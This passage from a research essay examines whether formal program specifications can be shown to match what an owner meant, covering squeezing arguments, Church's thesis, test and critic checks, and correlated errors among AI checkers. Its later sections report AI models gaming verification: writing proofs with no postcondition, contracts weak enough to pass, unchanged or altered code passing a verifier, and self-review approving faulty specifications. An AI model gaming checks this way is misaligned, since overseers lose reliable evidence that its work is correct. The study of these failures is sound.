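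Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything, calling it "insane and intolerable". On his account, an answer is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. Philosophers have proposed many other solutions, and Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys recent ones.

The argument against certification depends only on the mathematics. If the sceptic is also right about meaning, there may be no fact about what an owner meant, and so no correct answer for a check to give. The puzzle does affect how much a general rule can exclude. The postcondition r = x + y excludes every quus-like program at once, but only if the owner and the verifier use "+" for the same operation. In practice, people keep their usage aligned by writing manuals, reporting errors and correcting one another.

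Barman and colleagues point out that a language model under evaluation has no such continuing practice around it. It is tested on a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. In their addition experiments, models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Good results on the shorter numbers had not shown which rule the models would follow on the longer ones.

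### Sorting

General rules provide the best counterexamples to the claim that nobody can prove a specification right. In each case below, someone appears to prove that a formal text captures an informal idea, but at some step a person accepts something as binding. That step leaves a real gap if some people who might plausibly have left the same record would refuse to accept it. Otherwise, it is a formality.

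The simplest case is sorting. A contract for putting integers in ascending order needs two clauses:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

The first clause requires the result to be in ascending order. The second requires it to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring as often as before. The second clause is easy to leave out. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how to tell AI systems what to build, illustrates property-based testing with a sorting test that checks only the order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

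With both clauses, exactly one list of integers satisfies the contract for each input. The smallest number comes first, repeated as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. The owner only has to accept that "ascending order" has its usual meaning and that sorting neither adds nor removes numbers, which someone who asked for integers in ascending order would readily do.

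Now suppose the list contains staff records and the program sorts them by surname. Ben Khan comes before Ana Lee and Cleo Lee, but the contract doesn't determine which Lee comes first. With three Lees and two Khans, it accepts 3! × 2! = 12 results. A further clause can require the sort to be stable, so that records with equal surnames stay in their original order and only one result is possible.

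An owner who has just sorted the list by first name probably wants a stable sort, because sorting by surname will then leave the Lees in order of first name. Another owner might not care about stability, and would find the stable contract too strong because it rejects faster programs that would do just as well. Both could have typed "sort the staff by surname", so the acceptance step is a real gap here, though asking the owner one question would close it.

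### Squeezing arguments

The proof for integers is a small example of a method that logicians use to show that an informal idea coincides with a formal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces it to a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel, and philosophers call it a squeezing argument. The logician Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the steps. Take an informal notion and two formal ones, here called Low and High, and show that:

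1. everything that falls under Low falls under the informal notion;
2. everything that falls under the informal notion falls under High;
3. everything that falls under High falls under Low.

The first two steps only place the informal notion between two formal ones, which is possible even when the notion is vague. For example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. Step 3 fails for height because many men over five feet are not over seven. But when step 3 is a theorem, Low, High and the informal notion all cover exactly the same things.

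Kreisel applied this to the validity of arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Informally, an argument is valid by its form if no reinterpretation of its other words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Here Low means having a proof in a standard system of rules, and High means having no counterexample about the natural numbers. For instance, the argument "some things are F, some things are G, so some things are both" has a counterexample, because some numbers are even and some are odd, but none are both.

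An argument with a proof is valid, because each rule of the proof system preserves truth. A valid argument has no counterexample about numbers, because any counterexample would show that its form is invalid. And an argument with no counterexample about numbers has a proof, by the usual proof of the completeness theorem for first-order logic. So the informal notion of validity coincides with both formal ones.

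Sorting integers works the same way. Let Low contain the list you get by repeatedly taking out the smallest number left, and let High contain every ascending rearrangement of the input. The owner would accept the list in Low. The owner would reject any list that is out of order or has numbers missing or added, so every acceptable list is in High. There is only one ascending rearrangement, so High contains nothing outside Low. For staff records, step 3 fails because High also contains the lists with the two Lees in the other order.

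A machine can check step 3, which relates two formal notions. Steps 1 and 2 are about the informal notion, which in the sorting example is what the owner would accept. A squeezing argument can make the human part much easier, because the owner only has to judge whether some outputs are certainly good enough and others certainly are not, instead of judging a whole specification at once. But it gives a machine no way to make those judgements for the owner.

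Peter Smith argues that someone must also sharpen the everyday idea of a valid argument before a squeezing argument can start. The everyday idea is too loose to settle whether a contradiction implies everything, or whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. Logicians who insist that premises be relevant to conclusions would choose a different sharper idea. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* likewise concludes that such arguments fail to capture a single informal notion of validity. On the formal side, Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes worry that logicians can choose between several systems of interpretation and need criteria for which are suitable.

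Steps 1 and 2 are easy to accept once you adopt Kreisel's sharper notion, but adopting it is a substantive choice that some competent logicians refuse to make. "Remove duplicates" needs the same kind of sharpening before anyone can prove anything about it.

### Church's thesis

The best-known attempt to match a formal notion to an informal one is Church's thesis. According to the thesis, the functions on whole numbers that a person could calculate by mechanically following instructions are exactly the recursive functions, a class that logicians defined in the 1930s. Alonzo Church proposed it in 1936 as a definition, but Emil Post objected that calling it a definition hid a discovery in need of "continual verification" (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008, *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*).

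His worry had a precedent. For some time people thought that the primitive recursive functions, an earlier formal class, included everything computable. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that anyone could compute by following rules but that was not primitive recursive. Logicians later found that many different definitions of computability all gave the same class, the recursive functions. This is impressive evidence that the class is the right one, but Kreisel still asked what ruled out a systematic error. The six models that all copied a file in the wrong direction show why agreement alone doesn't settle such a question.

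Dershowitz and Gurevich instead start from four postulates about algorithms:

1. An algorithm moves from state to state in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, and replacing its elements with others in the same arrangement makes no difference.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step examines an unlimited amount of the state.
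4. At the start, the algorithm has only operations that are undeniably computable, such as basic arithmetic.

The proof uses an earlier theorem that any process satisfying the first three postulates behaves, step for step, like an abstract state machine. If the machine starts with only basic arithmetic, a programmer can simulate it in an ordinary programming language. Such programs compute only recursive functions, so every numerical function that an algorithm of this kind computes is recursive. The converse, that every recursive function has such an algorithm, is easier to prove.

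A machine could check this proof, but a person has to accept its postulates. Dershowitz and Gurevich acknowledge that anyone who believes in a computable function that is not recursive must reject at least one of them. By design, the postulates also exclude algorithms that make random choices or interact with their surroundings. In *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, Boker and Dershowitz try to put the thesis's multiple interpretations in order.

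In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Peter Smith argues that the hard part is finding the right High, a condition that every computable function certainly meets. He thinks Alan Turing's analysis is too restrictive, because Turing's imaginary machine writes on a tape of fixed shape, whereas people calculating by hand insert extra pages and throw old ones away. A condition can look like an obvious part of the informal idea and still exclude something that belongs to it.

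Anyone who means classical step-by-step calculation can accept the postulates with little hesitation. Mathematicians have examined the idea for decades, and a doubter has to name the postulate that fails. But computability is a public notion, so someone who says "I meant something else by it" is talking about a different notion and has not refuted Church's thesis. An owner who says the same about a contract has shown that it is inadequate, because the contract is supposed to capture what the owner meant.

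### Adopting a standard

Any owner can adopt a formal notion by decision, as Church did. Suppose a company is replacing an old payroll program and declares that whatever the old program does is right. Then for each input x, I(x) is the old program's output. The intent is in the record, and a proof that a specification accepts exactly those outputs shows that the specification is adequate. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes a less formal version, which grades specifications against traces captured from the running system.

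This is the most direct challenge to the second premise, and it succeeds once the owner has made the declaration, because a machine can then certify the specification relative to the old program. But only the owner has the authority to make the declaration. The machine can't infer it from the existence of an old program, since another owner might be replacing the same program because of its mistakes.

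Whether the declaration is a formality depends on whether the owner would stand by it after seeing what it implies. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, because Microsoft wanted compatibility with Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet that did the same. Given that decision, 29 February 1900 is a correct date. But an owner who adopted a reference program without knowing about such an error might well reverse the decision.

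Another difficulty is that people may not treat a published standard as binding. The PDF format has a well-maintained standard, many examples and many programs that read it. But when a document won't open, users tend to blame the program, so every program repairs faulty documents in a slightly different way. Galois worked on a formal specification of PDF for several years, but its researchers could not classify most of the documents in a large collection as either good or bad. Their specification matched neither what the programs do nor an agreed view of what they should do.

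Someone could still declare the written standard to be the intent, and a machine could check documents against a formal version of it. That specification might be sensible for an archive that accepts only strictly conforming files, but it would be wrong for someone who wants a program that opens the files people send.

### Systems that suit specification, and systems that do not

According to an essay from Galois, useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe behaviour at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it, and they don't change much when the system does. Designers and users also agree that the system should match them. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating system cores) suit such specifications naturally, and are also the best-known successes of formal verification. According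 to the essay, even these fit only because researchers spent half a century developing the means to specify them.

Jackson's distinction between the machine and its environment helps explain the list. A compiler translates a program from one formal language into another, and its main requirement is that the translation behave as the original does. People must first adopt a standard formal meaning for each language, which is a substantial step, but after that the requirement involves almost nothing outside the computer. A parser, which reads text and works out its structure, is similar if people agree on the grammar, but for PDF they don't.

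Requirements for user interfaces can be harder to state exactly. In Jackson's lift example, it is easy to formalize the requirement that the doors begin to open within half a second of a passenger pressing the button. It is harder to formalize "The operator interface must be easy to learn", which Jackson leaves out of the requirements he discusses. Someone could replace it with a measurable target, such as nine out of ten new operators finishing a set task within an hour, but whoever asked for the requirement would have to judge whether that is what they meant. A web browser is even harder to specify. Galois thinks that nobody could write a precise and coherent specification of one today, whereas verifying a large existing compiler would be possible but expensive.

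A no-fly zone has exact coordinates, but a program that must never let a drone enter it has only a measured position. Suppose the measurement is always within 5 metres of the true position and the drone can always stop within 20 metres. A specification can then require the program to start braking before the measured distance to the zone falls below 25 metres. The drone is still at least 20 metres away when it starts braking, so it stops in time. A verifier can confirm this reasoning and check the program, but a strong tailwind can make the assumption about stopping false.

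Other questions are about what people want. Has a drone "entered" the zone if a gust carries it across the edge for a second? Should it stay out if the only alternative is to come down in a crowd? The owner may never have considered these cases, and may not be entitled to decide them, since aviation authorities make rules about airspace. Rozier (2016) calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking aerospace and other autonomous systems.

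If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." It will still be possible to guarantee some narrower properties of systems that nobody can specify in full. For example, the Rust compiler can guarantee that a browser written in safe Rust is free of memory errors, without a specification of what a browser is.

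## How tests, reference specifications and critics stand in for intent

Most owners never adopt a formal standard for what their program should do. Developers still want to judge a specification's quality automatically, so their tools compare it with a proxy for intent that a machine can read, such as a test suite or a second specification.

Suppose the owner wants reading B of "remove duplicates", which keeps only the elements that occur once, and doesn't care about order. Contracts W and A are both faulty. W accepts the empty list as output, and A requires the output for [1,2,3,2,4] to include 2, which the owner wants removed. Several of the checks below can catch W. Whether they catch A depends on how the person or model behind the check interpreted the request.

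### Checking the form

The simplest check tests whether the specification is well formed. A compiler compares the text with the rules of the formal language, which the language's designers supplied, and rejects misspelled names and mismatched types. W and A both pass, as would a contract whose whole postcondition is the word "true". A stricter check could require the postcondition to mention both the input and the result, which would reject "true" but still accept W and A.

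In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write Lean specifications for 189 programming tasks under four set-ups. The compiler accepted a specification for 85 to 96% of the tasks, depending on the set-up, which is a measure of fluency in Lean. Nair and colleagues warn that an agent can cheat a grader that checks only whether a specification type-checks, since a well-typed statement can still express the wrong relation.

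### Tests and altered outputs

A test pairs an input with the output somebody expects, and a specification passes if it accepts the pair. Whoever writes the test therefore decides what counts as right. If the owner pairs [1,2,3,2,4] with [1,3,4], contract A fails. If the test is written by someone who had reading A in mind, the expected output is [1,2,3,4], so contract A passes and contract B, the one the owner needs, fails. Contract A also passes if no test input contains a repeat, because A and B then accept the same lists.

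W passes the test whichever reading the author intended, because it accepts both outputs. Tests that contain only correct outputs can't expose a specification whose only fault is accepting too much.

A model can write tests when nobody else has. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described an agent that writes tests for existing code. The agent infers what should always be true of the code from type annotations, documentation, function names and comments. For a function called `remove_duplicates`, with the owner's request as its comment, that material fits both readings, so the agent has to guess, and its tests then check the code against that guess.

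A tool can catch W by altering a correct output and checking that the specification rejects the altered version. Dropping the 4 from [1,3,4] leaves [1,3], which W accepts, so the tool reports a fault. But the tool treats an altered output as wrong only because it differs from the output it started from. If the tool starts from [1,2,3,4] and drops the 4, contract A rejects [1,2,3] and passes the check.

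### Lahiri's symbolic testing

Running these tests on a formal specification is harder than it sounds. A Dafny postcondition can make a claim about every integer, or refer to variables that exist only for the sake of the proof, and a computer can't simply execute it. Lahiri's 2024 tool has the verifier do the testing instead. It throws away the function's code and puts in its place a body that fixes the input and returns one chosen output. For contract W, the altered program would look roughly like this:

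```
method RemoveDuplicates(s) returns (r)
    ensures  (the two clauses of W)
{
    assume s == [1,2,3,2,4];
    r := [1,3,4];
}
```

If Dafny verifies this program, the contract accepts [1,3,4] for that input. The tool then replaces [1,3,4] with an altered output, such as [1,3], and runs Dafny again. The proof should now fail, but with W it succeeds, which shows that W also accepts a wrong output. The tool tries up to five altered outputs for each of three tests and reports the fraction that the contract rejects.

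One of Lahiri's examples is a function that should return the shared elements of two arrays. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected output is [4,5]. GPT-4's contract for this function had the same gap as W. It required every returned element to be in both arrays and none to repeat, but it didn't require all the shared elements to appear. The contract therefore rejected [6] but accepted the incomplete outputs [4] and [5]. It scored 0.6, although other researchers had labelled it strong.

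The method depends on treating a failed proof as a rejection, although a verifier's failure normally means only that it found no proof. Lahiri defends this on the grounds that the tool tries altered outputs only after Dafny has proved the contract for the correct ones. He conjectures that if the contract accepted an altered output, Dafny could prove it by much the same reasoning, because only one value has changed. That seems plausible for short lists.

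The tool could also test only 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, because it misread some of the Dafny files and the verifier could not complete some of the proofs. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier must consider every possible divisor up to 96. The scores for those 64 mostly agreed with the labels that people had assigned by hand. With a few exceptions, strong specifications scored above 0.66 and weak ones below.

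The tool also rejected the contract that GPT-4 had mistakenly written for reading A, but it could catch this misreading only because the expected outputs in the tests followed reading B. If whoever wrote the tests had taken reading A, it would have accepted that contract and rejected a correct contract for reading B.

Altered outputs can also miss an obvious gap in a specification. Lahiri's tool alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random value. His pair of assertions for reading B accepts [1,1,3,4], but dropping an element never exposes this, and an insertion does so only if the random value happens to be 1, 3 or 4. In his 2026 article, Lahiri says the alterations should reflect the mistakes that people and AI models naturally make. He also allows that an altered output may be acceptable, since an owner who doesn't care about order would be as happy with [5,4] as with [4,5].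 He therefore reports a fraction instead of a pass or a fail.

### Running the postcondition on wrong answers

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) produces wrong outputs on a much larger scale. Its 1,006 problems come from LeetCode and Codeforces, two competitive programming websites. Each problem has a Verus specification that experts have reviewed and a Rust program that provably meets it. A tool called Post2Exe translates the postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and returns yes or no, so the researchers can run it on thousands of cases.

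They get most of the wrong outputs by breaking correct programs. A language model writes five plausible but flawed versions of each program, and another tool makes small mechanical changes to the code. If this doesn't yield enough wrong outputs, they alter correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs, compared with at most 15 in Lahiri's experiment. Outputs from flawed programs are presumably closer to real mistakes than random insertions are.

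Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people reviewed the rest. The process found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs, although experts had already read them. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Adding that requirement fixed it.

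The standard here comes from the websites. The right outputs are those of the benchmark's own programs, which count as correct because the websites' judging software accepted them. If a website had meant reading A when it set the "remove duplicates" problem, [1,3,4] would be among the wrong outputs and contract A would pass every test.

Tests can also miss an error in the precondition when their inputs are chosen to satisfy it. Xie and colleagues use programs to generate inputs that provably satisfy each problem's own precondition. If a precondition wrongly excluded lists with repeats, no test would contain a repeat, and the postcondition tests would not reveal the error. Nair and colleagues built a specification by hand to demonstrate the danger. Its postcondition accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs that the function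 had to handle, so any program would verify against it. They don't claim that models often write such specifications. Xie and colleagues rely on expert review for preconditions, which they consider simple enough to check by eye.

Problems with several right answers are also awkward to test. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) counts 61 further problems in the benchmark's repository whose outputs each need a judging program written for that problem, and these have no test suites.

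Agarwal and colleagues take their wrong outputs from people's real mistakes. On Codeforces, once a program has passed the official tests, a rival can try to "hack" it by submitting an input meant to break it. Codeforces then checks whether the input is valid and whether the program's output is right. The researchers turn invalid inputs into tests of the precondition and wrong outputs into tests of the postcondition, then compile each specification into Rust and run it. The median problem has only 29 wrong outputs, but each comes from a program that had passed the official tests.

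OpenAI's gpt5.3-codex wrote specifications for 581 problems, and 77% of the specifications accepted every input and output they should. The figure fell to 58% when they also had to reject everything they should. The contest organisers supplied the standard, so this check would also approve contract A if the organisers had meant reading A.

### Comparison with a reference specification

Some benchmarks have an expert write a reference specification and compare the model's version with it. The crudest comparisons measure resemblance. Contracts A and B share two of their three clauses, so they resemble each other closely even though no output for [1,2,3,2,4] satisfies both. One measure that Nair and colleagues examine counts the names and operators that two specifications share but ignores numbers. By that measure, a Lean translation of contract B would perfectly match a copy in which "occurs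 exactly once" was changed to "occurs exactly twice".

A stricter method tries to prove that the candidate and reference specifications imply each other. A proof shows that the two are equivalent, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether they are. Lahiri adds that a yes-or-no result is too coarse to be a useful grade, because it treats a contract missing one clause the same as one that accepts everything.

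The standard in both cases is the reference, and the expert who wrote it had to interpret the request too. If the expert chose reading A, contract A passes, with a machine-checked proof that it is equivalent to the reference. That proof would be valid, but it would show only that two people, or a person and a model, had formalized the same reading.

### Agreement and regeneration

Another kind of check looks for disagreement among existing artifacts instead of comparing them with an outside standard. Xie and colleagues cite Clover, a system for Dafny that checks whether code, specifications and proofs are consistent. Such a check might verify the code against the contract and then have a model compare both with an English description. If any two disagree, at least one is wrong.

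Agreement is weaker evidence, especially when one model wrote everything, because a model that adopts reading A will use it in the code, the contract and the comment. Replacing the comment with the owner's own words would not help, because "remove duplicates" fits both readings. That replacement might help with W, since a model that compares W with almost any description should detect that W accepts the empty list.

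Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, test a specification by checking whether the program can be rebuilt from it. Their system takes a session in which a developer at a company guided an AI model through a code change, and extracts a specification in English rather than a formal language. A second model, with access to neither the conversation nor the finished code, then writes the change from scratch using the specification. The rebuilt code can earn three points for passing tests, two for meeting a list of conditions on its behaviour, and one for an overall judgement that it does what the conversation called for. Over 72 sessions, the mean score was 5.06 out of 6, rising to 5.74 after the system revised the specifications.

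The method is good at exposing omissions. One session concerned a tool for deleting leftover records. The developer's summary of the change, used as a specification, scored 0.5. Among other things, it omitted the requirement to count failed reads separately from failed deletions, so the rebuilt code counted them together. The extracted specification included this requirement and scored 6.

The rebuilt code is still checked only against the original code and the conversation. Paltenghi and Chandra acknowledge that they treat whatever is observable in the session as a sufficient expression of the requirements. They list the conditions without looking at the specification, to avoid a circular test, but they validate the conditions on the original code. If the original keeps one copy of each element and the owner has not noticed, a specification for reading A will lead to code that repeats the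 mistake.

Even W might pass. A model given W and the name `remove_duplicates` will probably write a sensible program, quite possibly the same as the original, rather than one that returns the empty list. The two programs then match because the second model filled the gap in W with a guess, so the comparison doesn't reveal the gap.

### Models as critics

The most flexible check is a language model that reads the request and the specification and looks for faults. It compares the specification with its own interpretation of the request, which comes partly from its training. A capable critic should spot that W accepts the empty list. It will approve contract A if it interprets "remove duplicates" the way most programs implement it.

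Agarwal and colleagues measured how many faulty specifications a critic can miss even when the request is fairly clear. They asked gpt5.3-codex to judge 191 specifications it had written, each of which compiled but had failed at least one of their concrete test cases. It approved 49 of them, or 26%.

The sample contained only specifications that had failed a test, 191 in all, so the experiment could not reveal faults that a critic would notice and the tests would miss. The model was also judging its own work, and newer models may well do better. Still, the experiment shows that running a specification finds errors that reading it doesn't, which is a good reason to do both.

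Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines critics where nobody has written down the standard. In this study, a logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Such a bug may not crash the program, so ordinary automatic tools rarely detect it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite and three other projects, and tried each method three times on each bug.

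When the researchers told Anthropic's model Mythos 5 which rule the code broke, it found all 21 bugs by trying to construct informal proofs that the code was correct, and 20 by reviewing the code. When they didn't tell it the rule, it had to work out from the code what counted as correct, and it found 8 of the same 21 bugs with informal proofs and 11 with code review.

Better models work out more of the intent. Without being told the rule, the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs, while the older Sonnet 4.5 found one. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs. Critics can still find real bugs, as the methods also turned up 316 others in old versions of the projects, of which 189 were already known or fixed.

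A reported bug is easy to use because it comes with something to check, such as an input on which the program misbehaves. A report that finds no bugs is much harder to interpret. With Mythos 5, the best unaided method missed 10 of the 21 bugs, so such a report would have given a developer little basis for concluding that the code was correct. A critic that finds no fault in a contract likewise gives little basis for concluding that the contract is right. These experiments had a settled answer because the developers had already decided that the behaviour was a bug, but for a new contract, the owner may be the only person who could decide that.

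### Checking the standard

"Code can be tested against specifications, but who tests the specifications?" Lahiri asks in the 2026 article. The same question applies to the tests, reference specifications and critics used to check them. Each proxy is a text or program that somebody produced, and it can itself be wrong. Lahiri's tests, for example, contained a miscopied value for the cube of 5.

| Standard | What could check it | What that further check relies on |
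|---|---|---|
| Expected outputs | A trusted program that computes them | Its programmer's reading of the request |
| Altered outputs, presumed wrong | A judging program for the problem | Its author's view of which answers are right |
| A reference specification | Expected and altered outputs | Whoever decided which outputs are right |
| The original code | A specification | The same kind of text that needed checking |
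| A critic's verdict | Specifications already labelled good or bad | The people who labelled them |

The software that makes the comparison can also be wrong. Linux has a component that inspects small programs before the kernel runs them and rejects any it can't show to be safe. According to Antipov, Anthropic's researchers found more than a hundred faults in it. One, dating from 2020, let through programs that read memory they should not have.

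In practice these chains are short, and they end in one of three ways. VeriContest's chain ends in a convention. A postcondition has to reject certain outputs because they differ from what the benchmark's program returns, and that program counts as correct because the website's judging software accepted it. That is enough in a programming contest, where competitors have agreed that an answer is right if the judge accepts it, but an owner who types "remove duplicates" has made no such agreement.

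A chain of checks can also be circular. If a model writes the code, the contract and the description, and the tool checks each against the others, all three can pass without being compared with anything the owner supplied. These checks can catch careless errors, since a model that makes a mistake in the contract may not repeat it in the code, but they can't catch a misreading the model started with.

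Otherwise the chain ends with a person who judges whether outputs are right. If that person is the owner, the check compares the specification with intent, at least for the cases the owner looked at. If the person is a contractor or a benchmark author, the check compares the specification with that person's interpretation of the intent.

### Stacking imperfect checks

Engineers seldom expect certainty from any single safeguard, so a natural response is to combine several imperfect checks. With enough of them, perhaps so few bad specifications would get through that the lack of a guarantee would not matter.

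A made-up example shows both the appeal and the difficulty of combining checks. Suppose a model writes 10,000 specifications, 2,000 of them bad, and runs them through three checks. Each check misses 10% of the bad specifications and never rejects a good one. If the checks miss things independently, the first lets through 200 bad specifications, the second lets through 20 of those, and the third lets through 2. About 0.025% of the accepted specifications are then bad, a rate many owners would accept.

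Now suppose that 5% of the bad specifications, or 100, rest on a misreading that all three checks share. All of them get through. To keep each check exactly as good as before, let it also miss 100 of the other 1,900, or one in 19, independently of the rest:

```
independent misses:   2,000 × (1/10)³        = 2
                      2 / 8,002              ≈ 0.025% of accepted specifications

shared misreading:    100 + 1,900 × (1/19)³  ≈ 100.3
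                      100.3 / 8,100.3        ≈ 1.2% of accepted specifications
```

The proportion of bad specifications is about fifty times higher when the checks share a misreading than when their errors are independent. Each check still misses 200 out of 2,000 in both cases, so measuring the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference. A fourth check would cut the independent figure by another factor of ten, but if it shared the misreading too, the higher figure would stay at about 1.2%.

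It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent, and there is old evidence against it. Paltenghi and Chandra liken their regeneration test to N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 experiment. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million inputs. Individually the programs were very reliable. But several of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, so people working separately can still make mistakes at the same difficult point.

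Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Exam-style questions differ greatly from formal contracts, so the 60% doesn't carry over, but the finding is evidence against treating a second model as an independent opinion. The six models that all copied a file in the wrong direction are a small example closer to formal specification.

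The model that checks a piece of work often comes from the same family as the model that produced it. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code produced by the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The team's agents also test the code, so the reviews are not its only safeguard. But if Claude writes a test from its own understanding of the task, the test and the code may contain the same misreading.

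Nobody seems to have measured what share of bad specifications rest on a misreading shared by several checks, and 5% is only an assumption. Measuring it would take a collection of specifications whose faults were found some other way, ideally by the owners who made the requests. The share may be low for faults like the one in W, which are faults on any sensible reading, and stacking checks should then work well. For contract A it may be close to 100%, because every check that reads the same ambiguous request could misread it for the same reason.

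If three checks all use the same record, they are equivalent to a single, more elaborate check of that record, so the limit on accuracy derived earlier applies to their combined verdict. Variety among the models matters less than whether any check uses information the others lack. If the owner wrote down the expected output for [1,2,3,2,4] before seeing any contract, that one example would be enough to reject contract A, no matter how many models had approved it.

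## How often AI models write weak specifications, and why

The harm done by imperfect checks depends on how many bad specifications reach them. Logic alone gives reason to expect many weak ones, because a verifier cannot reject a specification for being weak.

Suppose a specification S implies another, S′, meaning that S′ accepts every output S accepts. Then any program that meets S also meets S′:

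```
f meets S:        S accepts the output f(x) for every allowed input x
S implies S′:     S′ accepts whatever S accepts
so f meets S′:    S′ accepts f(x) for every allowed input x
```

Contract A implies contract W, for example, so every program that meets A also meets W. Deleting a clause from a contract's postcondition or adding a condition to its precondition can only weaken the contract or leave it unchanged, so a program proved to meet the original also meets the new version. Deleting every postcondition clause leaves the empty contract, `ensures true`, which every program meets.

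Weakening a specification usually makes the proof easier, though there are exceptions. For example, it is awkward to prove directly that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a square, but easy to prove the stronger claim that the sum is n², because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it to n² gives (n + 1)². Proofs about loops also often need a stronger claim. But the stronger claim implies the weaker one, so weakening never makes a provable specification unprovable.

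Callers create pressure for stronger contracts, since a weak one may make a caller's proof fail, as with Abs(3). But the outermost function has no verified caller. Only the owner relies on its contract, and the owner may never notice that it is weak.

Suppose a model drafts 100 contracts, half adequate and half weak, and the verifier accepts a program for 40% of the adequate ones and 80% of the weak ones. These rates are invented. The accepted contracts are then 20 adequate and 40 weak, so two-thirds are weak. If developers train the model on the accepted contracts each round, and it learns to write the two kinds in that proportion, the weak share of accepted contracts rises to four-fifths in the next round and eight-ninths in the round after that. Selecting only for acceptance is enough to cause this increase, even if nobody prefers weak contracts.

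### Proofs with no postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues report the most extreme figures. They reproduced a 2025 system in which a model writes a Dafny program, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. On two other sets of problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and about nine in ten of those had no postcondition.

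In such a proof, Dafny still checks properties such as termination, but not that the answer is right. Most of the answers were right, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's tests and 77.4% passed a tougher version, but the proofs added little to that evidence.

Vempaty and colleagues consider the prompt a plausible explanation for this result. It contained an example from the original system, in which a function has no postcondition and a main program lists expected results in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes those statements during verification and checks them only at run time. Opus produced programs with the same structure. The researchers ran no controlled comparison to separate the prompt's effect from the model's own tendencies.

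The 1.9% figure covers only postconditions that mention a named definition from a separate specification file, so it is not the share of good specifications. It excludes good postconditions written in place, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, and includes postconditions whose named definition is always true. The 94.7% figure is more reliable because identifying a missing postcondition requires no interpretation.

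Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system, in which one agent writes the specification and another writes the code. It labels a component as verified only if a postcondition refers to the specification. Before they added this rule, an internal audit found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted would have violated it. After adding it, they generated Rust programs for two benchmarks and ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests. On the first benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and on the second, the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

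A proved program can fail a test because its contract doesn't capture the requirement, or because of a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that feeds inputs to the program, or in the tests. Nobody diagnosed the failures one by one, so the two percentages are best read as upper limits on how often a bad contract let through a faulty program that these tests could catch.

A correct program can still have a bad contract. For the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed their tests, the researchers also checked the contracts, running the postconditions with Post2Exe and comparing the preconditions with the benchmark's. Only 535 of the programs, or 41%, passed every check. The other 59% didn't necessarily have weak contracts, since some may have been too strong, but the result suggests that passing tests is poor evidence of a good contract.

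### Specifications written from code

In many experiments, the model starts with finished code and has to add a specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 782 Java methods, using six models with eleven prompts from three earlier projects, as well as two older tools that use no language model. A verifier accepted 14,936 of the outputs, but 22.7% of those had no postcondition. In more than half of these cases, the model or tool had returned the original method with no specification at all. Another 5.6% of the accepted outputs contained code that the model had changed, usually in the method body.

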